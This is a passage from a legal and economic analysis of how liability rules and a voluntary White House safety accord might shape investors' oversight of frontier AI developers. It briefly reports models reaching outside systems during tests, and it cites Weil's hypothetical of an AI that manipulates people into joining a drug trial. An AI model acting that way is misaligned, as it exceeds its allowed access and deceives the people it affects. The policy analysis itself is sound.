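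Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of controls that the companies agreed to. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether the models do what their developers intend) and try to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

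The accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls it a light regulatory approach. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories didn't choose a common auditor or testing method, so each company can presumably pick the auditor it prefers.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. As of early December, the promised committees and auditors were still mostly plans, although Anthropic already had a safety committee on its board.

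The membership of some of these committees is not obvious. xAI is part of SpaceX, so its committee would have to come from SpaceX's board, which answers to Musk because he controls the company. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company could treat it as the promised committee or create another.

Ignoring the accord doesn't break any law, so it wouldn't give shareholders the knowing violation that an oversight claim usually needs. But the accord could still change what directors know. An outside auditor's warning that a test environment leaks would be a much stronger red flag than a complaint that never left the engineering department, and shareholders could probably get it by demanding board records. A record of repairs would help the directors, as it did at Boeing. Outside backers are not part of this chain of reports.

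Investor liability probably did not cause the accord. The companies signed it after three of them disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and at a time when many people wanted binding laws. The companies may have seen a voluntary promise as an easy way to prevent those laws, and the president had his own reasons to prefer "self-policing".

### What would show that liability mattered

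An accident brings bad press, worried customers, regulators and lawsuits together, so an investor's reaction rarely shows which of these it feared. A better test would be how investors react to a legal change that happens without an accident. In May 2025, for example, Judge Conway let Garcia's claims against Google continue. If Microsoft or Amazon had no other obvious reason to rewrite its contracts in the following months, but changed a right of approval into a right to be informed, that would be strong evidence that liability leads investors to give up control. If they asked for more tests instead, that would be evidence that liability leads them to increase oversight.

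What Microsoft's lawyers wrote before Dolliver's letter would be the most useful evidence of why the company gave up its observer seat. If they wrote about competition law, that would confirm what the reporters suspected. If they warned about what an observer might learn and how an injured person's lawyer could use it, that would be the first direct sign that a frontier developer's backer had withdrawn for the reason the economic model suggests.

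Minutes of OpenAI's board and safety committee from August and September 2026 could show who proposed each of that year's pauses and when the lawyers spoke. The order matters because a lawyer who approved a pause after engineers had decided on it didn't cause it. Insurers' correspondence could show whether an insurer refused to renew a policy until OpenAI isolated its tests properly, or raised the premium without asking for any changes. The banks preparing a share offering might also have asked for proof of the safety claims in a draft prospectus.

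Testimony would help if executives were asked specific questions, such as whether they ever withdrew staff from a safety review, stopped requesting a report or dropped a demand for more tests after speaking to a lawyer. Asking whether they worried about lawsuits would be less useful, because an executive can truthfully say that she worried about everything.

Much of this evidence is legally privileged, and the fight over Meta's research shows how hard it can be to get, so its absence from the Musk trial doesn't prove much. The ChatGPT injury cases in San Francisco are more likely to produce it, because the plaintiffs there have to find out what Microsoft did about the safety of particular models. If those cases reach discovery, an obvious request would be the papers that staff prepared for the Deployment Safety Board. Comparing papers from before and after the Adams estate sued in December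 2025 could show whether Microsoft became more careful, less involved or neither.

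## Proposals to change who is liable

An investor in an AI developer is usually liable for an accident only if the investor itself did something wrong, which can include helping carelessly with safety. Legal scholars, an advocacy group and California's legislature have proposed other rules. Four questions help in judging these proposals: who would have to pay, whether intervening would increase an investor's liability, whether anyone would still have money to pay after a disaster, and how an investor could avoid the rule.

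### Shareholders who pay in proportion

The most far-reaching proposal is Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), which would end limited liability for torts but keep it for ordinary debts. The reason for the distinction is that a bank can examine a company's assets before lending, while someone the company injures has no such chance. If the company couldn't pay all the damages, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall, in proportion to its stake in the company.

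In Hansmann and Kraakman's example, a rich investor owns 5 percent of a hotel company and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire causes $200 million more in damages than the company can pay. If each owner were liable for the whole sum, as partners are, the investor could owe $200 million. Under the proposed rule he would owe 5 percent of it, or $10 million, and the victims might never collect the rest. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this because an investor who owes only his own part doesn't need to keep checking how rich the other shareholders are, so people can go on trading shares freely.

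If an accident caused $100 billion more in damages than Anthropic could pay, Amazon would owe $14.7 billion, Google $13.7 billion and the seven founders together about $13 billion. Someone who had bought 100 shares at the offer price, for $8,300, would owe about $750. Anthropic's trust would owe nothing because it has no claim on profits, so the rule can exempt a party that controls the company.

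Intervening on safety wouldn't change these amounts, but Amazon could still owe more for reviewing a model badly unless a legislature also abolished the existing claims. Hansmann and Kraakman also expect large stakes in risky companies to become less attractive, which would leave fewer big shareholders to watch the managers. They think this loss of oversight would be small, but it might be larger at an AI developer, where a few backers are among the only outsiders who can judge whether a test was any good.

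Shareholders might try to sell before anyone sued, so Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned shares on a "liability date". This would be the earliest of the day claims were filed, the day managers learned that claims were very likely, and the day the company dissolved without a successor. If an AI agent attacked a hospital in June and managers soon realised that the patients would sue, an investor that sold in August would still owe its part of the damages. But an investor that had pushed for a careless launch in March and sold in May would owe nothing.

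The two professors doubt that damages would often exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. On that assumption, someone with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe at most $25,000. Damages from AI could be larger. If an accident caused $10 trillion of harm and Anthropic could pay its full value at the offer price, the shortfall would be about eight times that value. Amazon would owe $1.3 trillion of it, which might bankrupt it too.

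California made shareholders liable for all corporate debts in proportion to their shareholdings from 1849 to 1931, and its economy still grew. But tort claims against shareholders seem to have been rare in those years, so this history provides little evidence about whether the rule made companies careful.

### How shareholders might escape

In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) respond to the law professor Joseph Grundfest, who thought investors would arrange their holdings so that nobody could collect from them. He argued that companies could raise money through convertible notes and other securities that resemble shares. Small shareholders would owe too little to be worth pursuing, and foreign shareholders might live where courts refused to enforce the judgment.

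Under the proposal, judges could count convertible notes as shares when a company had used them to evade liability. Counting all of Amazon's Anthropic notes would raise its bill in the example from $14.7 billion to $23.8 billion. But a judge would first have to find that Amazon had used the notes to evade liability, and Amazon could point to other reasons for holding them.

To collect from small shareholders, Hansmann and Kraakman would have Congress gather the claims in one court and charge shareholders who refused to pay the cost of pursuing them. They admit that foreign shareholders are the hardest problem. In industries with large tort risks, they would require perhaps 60 percent of shareholders to be American residents, institutions with substantial assets in the United States, or residents of countries that had agreed to let American courts reach them. Heavily insured companies could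 be exempt. Such a rule would matter to AI developers because they have raised money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds.

A developer could also hand its most dangerous work to a small company whose owners had little to lose. Hansmann and Kraakman think this would be uncommon, because most people who can afford a chemical plant have other assets worth suing for. They add that lenders won't finance most of the cost, since specialised equipment is poor security for a loan. Their exception is assets like oil tankers, which a lender can easily resell. A data centre full of standard chips seems closer to this exception, because the chips could be resold too.

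Glynn, in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, would make a company's top officers, rather than its shareholders, liable for its torts. An AI developer's chief executive could then be liable even if he had no part in the wrong. Hansmann and Kraakman had already objected to similar ideas because the damages could far exceed any manager's wealth. They argued that cautious managers would resign or spend too much on safety, while others would take a very high salary and gamble, knowing that they could never pay the damages.

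### Rivals who pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making other developers liable instead of shareholders. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, its competitors would owe the rest. A formula would set each competitor's share according to its riskiness, using figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover claims against a failed insurer. The responsible company would normally have to exhaust its own money first, so that it had less reason to take risks at its competitors' expense.

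In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects rival developers to start watching one another if they have to share the cost of each other's disasters. At present, a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a competitor's disaster may bring it business. If it had to pay part of the cost of that disaster, it would have a reason to share a good method for isolating agents or to insist on outside audits for all developers. Developers also understand the technology better than regulators do and can react faster. Friedman notes that large American law firms compete for clients and still insure one another through mutual companies.

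The rule would affect investors through the value of their shares, and no investor would owe more for having intervened. It would have an especially useful effect on a fund that owned 1 percent of every developer. In the earlier example, where one developer's collapse added $500 billion to its rivals' value, such a fund gained only $3 million from a safety measure. If the rivals also had to pay $200 billion to the victims, the fund would gain $7 million from the same measure.

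However, the money might not be available when people needed it. An accident large enough to bankrupt one AI developer could lead governments to restrict all of them, which would make all their shares fall at once. Friedman also accepts that his scheme does little if courts rarely hold the first developer liable.

Competitors who are given a reason to cooperate can also use it as an excuse to collude. Suppose four developers agree to postpone their next models by six months. The delay gives them time for testing, but it also helps them avoid a price war. If it saves one company $200 million in expected payments for its rivals' accidents and adds $5 billion to its profits, the profits better explain the agreement.

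Friedman thinks sincere cooperation on safety would be lawful under the "rule of reason", by which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. He is probably right about shared tools and audits but too optimistic about joint delays. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, and argued that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was unsafe.

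Companies can also cooperate to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of using a joint agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled without admitting it. AI developers that shared liability might have a further reason to protect one another. A company that knew about a flaw in a rival's system would want it repaired before an accident, but after one it would owe money only if the victims won, so it might help the rival defeat their claims.

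A narrow antitrust exemption could cover shared tests, containment tools and incident reports but exclude prices and release dates. An independent body could pass the information along so that competitors had less reason to meet. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks some such intermediary is necessary because developers that share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law. Under the narrow exemption, developers still could not agree to delay a release, even when safety required it. A government agency could perhaps approve such delays case by case.

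### Developers that pay more often

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill, published in July, that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

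The bill exempts infrastructure providers, so a cloud company that only rented computing power to a developer would not be liable under it. But the bill preserves existing claims, so the same company could still be sued for doing safety work badly. The new liability would fall on companies that "train or control" frontier models. A plaintiff might argue that the OpenAI Foundation controls a model if the foundation's safety committee can block the model's release.

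The bill would affect other investors through the value of their shares. If an accident caused $12 billion of harm and the developer had to pay for it, a 27 percent owner would bear $3.24 billion, on top of any other fall in the value of its shares. But once an accident has wiped out the developer's value, the owner loses nothing more under strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's summary doesn't pair the bill with compulsory insurance or a shared fund, so victims of the largest accidents could win in court and still go unpaid.

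In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil also supports strict liability. He thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. A court might likewise check whether an AI developer ran the usual tests without asking whether it should have released the model at all.

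To address harms that nobody could pay for, Weil would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk of catastrophe that such a system posed.

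How well punitive damages work depends on how often near misses occur. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court can charge the developer $10 billion after each one to cover the full $10 trillion. If there are only ten, the court would have to charge $1 trillion each time, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then be too weak and that regulators might have to approve models in advance.

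This timing helps victims because the developer is still solvent, and it helps deterrence because shareholders lose money while someone can still fix the problem. But the Constitution may not allow such large punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages will rarely be lawful if they are ten or more times the compensation. If the drug trial caused $50 million of injuries, a $10 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. The Court upheld an even higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. However, that potential harm was a few million dollars, and a court can estimate such an amount far more easily than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

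Investors wouldn't owe more for intervening unless they were responsible for the harm. The developer could try to avoid the charge by hiding near misses or, as Weil acknowledges, by moving to a country with weaker rules.

### Protection in exchange for oversight

Ball proposes reducing liability for developers that accept more oversight. A developer could volunteer for checks by a private body that the government would authorise and supervise. Participating developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Several private bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to be the most lenient.

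The survivors of the Florida State University shooting allege that a customer misused ChatGPT, so this protection might have shielded OpenAI from their suits. It wouldn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no customer.

Investors would have good reason to push a developer to join, because protection from lawsuits would make their shares in it more valuable. But if only the developer were protected, people who could no longer sue OpenAI, for example, would have more reason to sue its investor Microsoft. Investors would then ask for protection too, and if they got it, some victims might have nobody left to sue who could pay.

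California considered a similar exchange in SB 813. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow in 2025, as the bill's source. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version under which certification might have protected developers in civil suits. The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such protection.

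The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one, and those that do may pay it only if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California's deadline for setting its criteria.

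If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could cite a favourable audit in its defence, and victims could cite audit warnings that the developer had ignored. The provision covers suits over a defendant's development, modification or use of AI, so it might not apply to a suit against an investor that had only paid for the audit. A judge could still admit the audit in such a suit under the ordinary rules of evidence.

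### The nuclear industry's shared bill

American law on nuclear accidents combines a shared fund with protection for suppliers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator's insurance covers anyone liable for a reactor accident, including the company that designed the reactor. Lawyers call this channelling, because the operator pays whoever was at fault. Each site carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor. The act caps liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion.

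Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that a cap on payments doesn't limit the harm. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. They still think a cap could encourage AI developers to accept rigorous safety standards. Weil disagrees because he thinks a cap makes sense only if the law's main aim is to compensate victims. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for frontier AI.

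The nuclear industry is also a partial test of Friedman's theory. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, but operators didn't create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants, until 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute shows that competitors can monitor one another, but the accident and the fear of tougher regulation probably did more to bring it about than the shared payments. Most operators were local monopolies, so they couldn't take one another's customers and had little to gain from a cartel.

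More than ninety reactors contribute to the American nuclear fund. A similar fund for AI would have far fewer contributors to share the cost. Five AI developers would have to pay $20 billion each to raise $100 billion. An investor could also avoid the fund by backing a company too small to belong to it.

| Rule | Who pays | Does intervening add to an investor's liability? | Money after a disaster |
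|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shareholder liability | Every shareholder, by size of stake | Not under the new rule; existing claims remain | More, if courts can collect it |
| Shared residual liability | The developer, then its rivals | Not under the new rule; existing claims remain | More, unless the whole industry loses its value |
| Strict liability | The developer | Not under the new rule; existing claims remain | Only what the developer has |
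| Punitive damages for near misses | Whoever was responsible, usually the developer | Only if the investor was itself responsible | Courts collect before the disaster |
| Ball's exchange | Developers pay less often | Existing claims against investors could remain | Less for victims of misuse |
| SB 813 | Nobody new | No change | No change |
| Nuclear-style channelling | The developer's insurance, then its rivals | No, because the fund pays for others' mistakes | Up to the cap |

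### A safe harbour for investors

Channelling all liability to the developer, as nuclear law does to plant operators, would let Microsoft's engineers help test a model without fear of a ruinous lawsuit. It would also protect Microsoft if the company pressed for a hasty release. A narrower law could protect only safety work, much as the 1996 act let lenders inspect factories without becoming liable for pollution.

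Such a law could provide that an investor doesn't become liable by demanding or paying for a test, a delay or an outside audit, or by reporting a danger to the board or the state. It wouldn't protect an investor that asked for shorter tests or supplied a faulty safeguard.

The argument for a safe harbour is that if only investors who intervene can be held liable, that risk can deter an investor from asking for a worthwhile test. A safe harbour would remove the deterrent, and would help small investors most because they are the easiest to deter.

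If the protection covered careless reviews, injured people would bear much of the loss. In the hospital case, the families would lose their claim against the cloud company for its bad review, and the developer is already bankrupt. The cloud company's engineers might also take less care. A legislature could fully protect an investor that demands or pays for a review, but protect one that does the review itself only if it carries enough insurance to compensate people harmed by its mistakes.

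A safe harbour that is too broad could encourage sham oversight. Suppose an investor faces $1 billion in expected damages for approving a hasty launch, and any safety review would protect it from that claim. It would be willing to pay $10 million for a friendly auditor's letter. The safe harbour should therefore cover only claims based on the safety work itself. An investor would then gain nothing from a sham review, because doing nothing would be just as safe.

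The law could also adopt SB 813's ban on payments that depend on the result, and require the auditor to send its full findings to the developer's board. A sham audit would then be harder to sustain, because directors who knowingly ignored a serious finding could breach their oversight duty. An investor that hid or altered the findings would lose its protection.

Courts would still have to decide how plaintiffs could use an investor's letter demanding a repair. The law could bar plaintiffs from using the letter to show that the investor ran the tests, just as American courts don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove earlier carelessness. But plaintiffs should be able to use it to prove that the investor knew about the flaw. Otherwise, an investor could send one letter and then lend staff to get the same dangerous test running on time.

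Pollution rose after the 1996 act, which is a reason for caution. But a passive AI backer already faces little liability, so a narrow safe harbour would remove less of the pressure to be careful than the act did. A backer that expects a delay to cost it more than an accident would still have no new reason to intervene.
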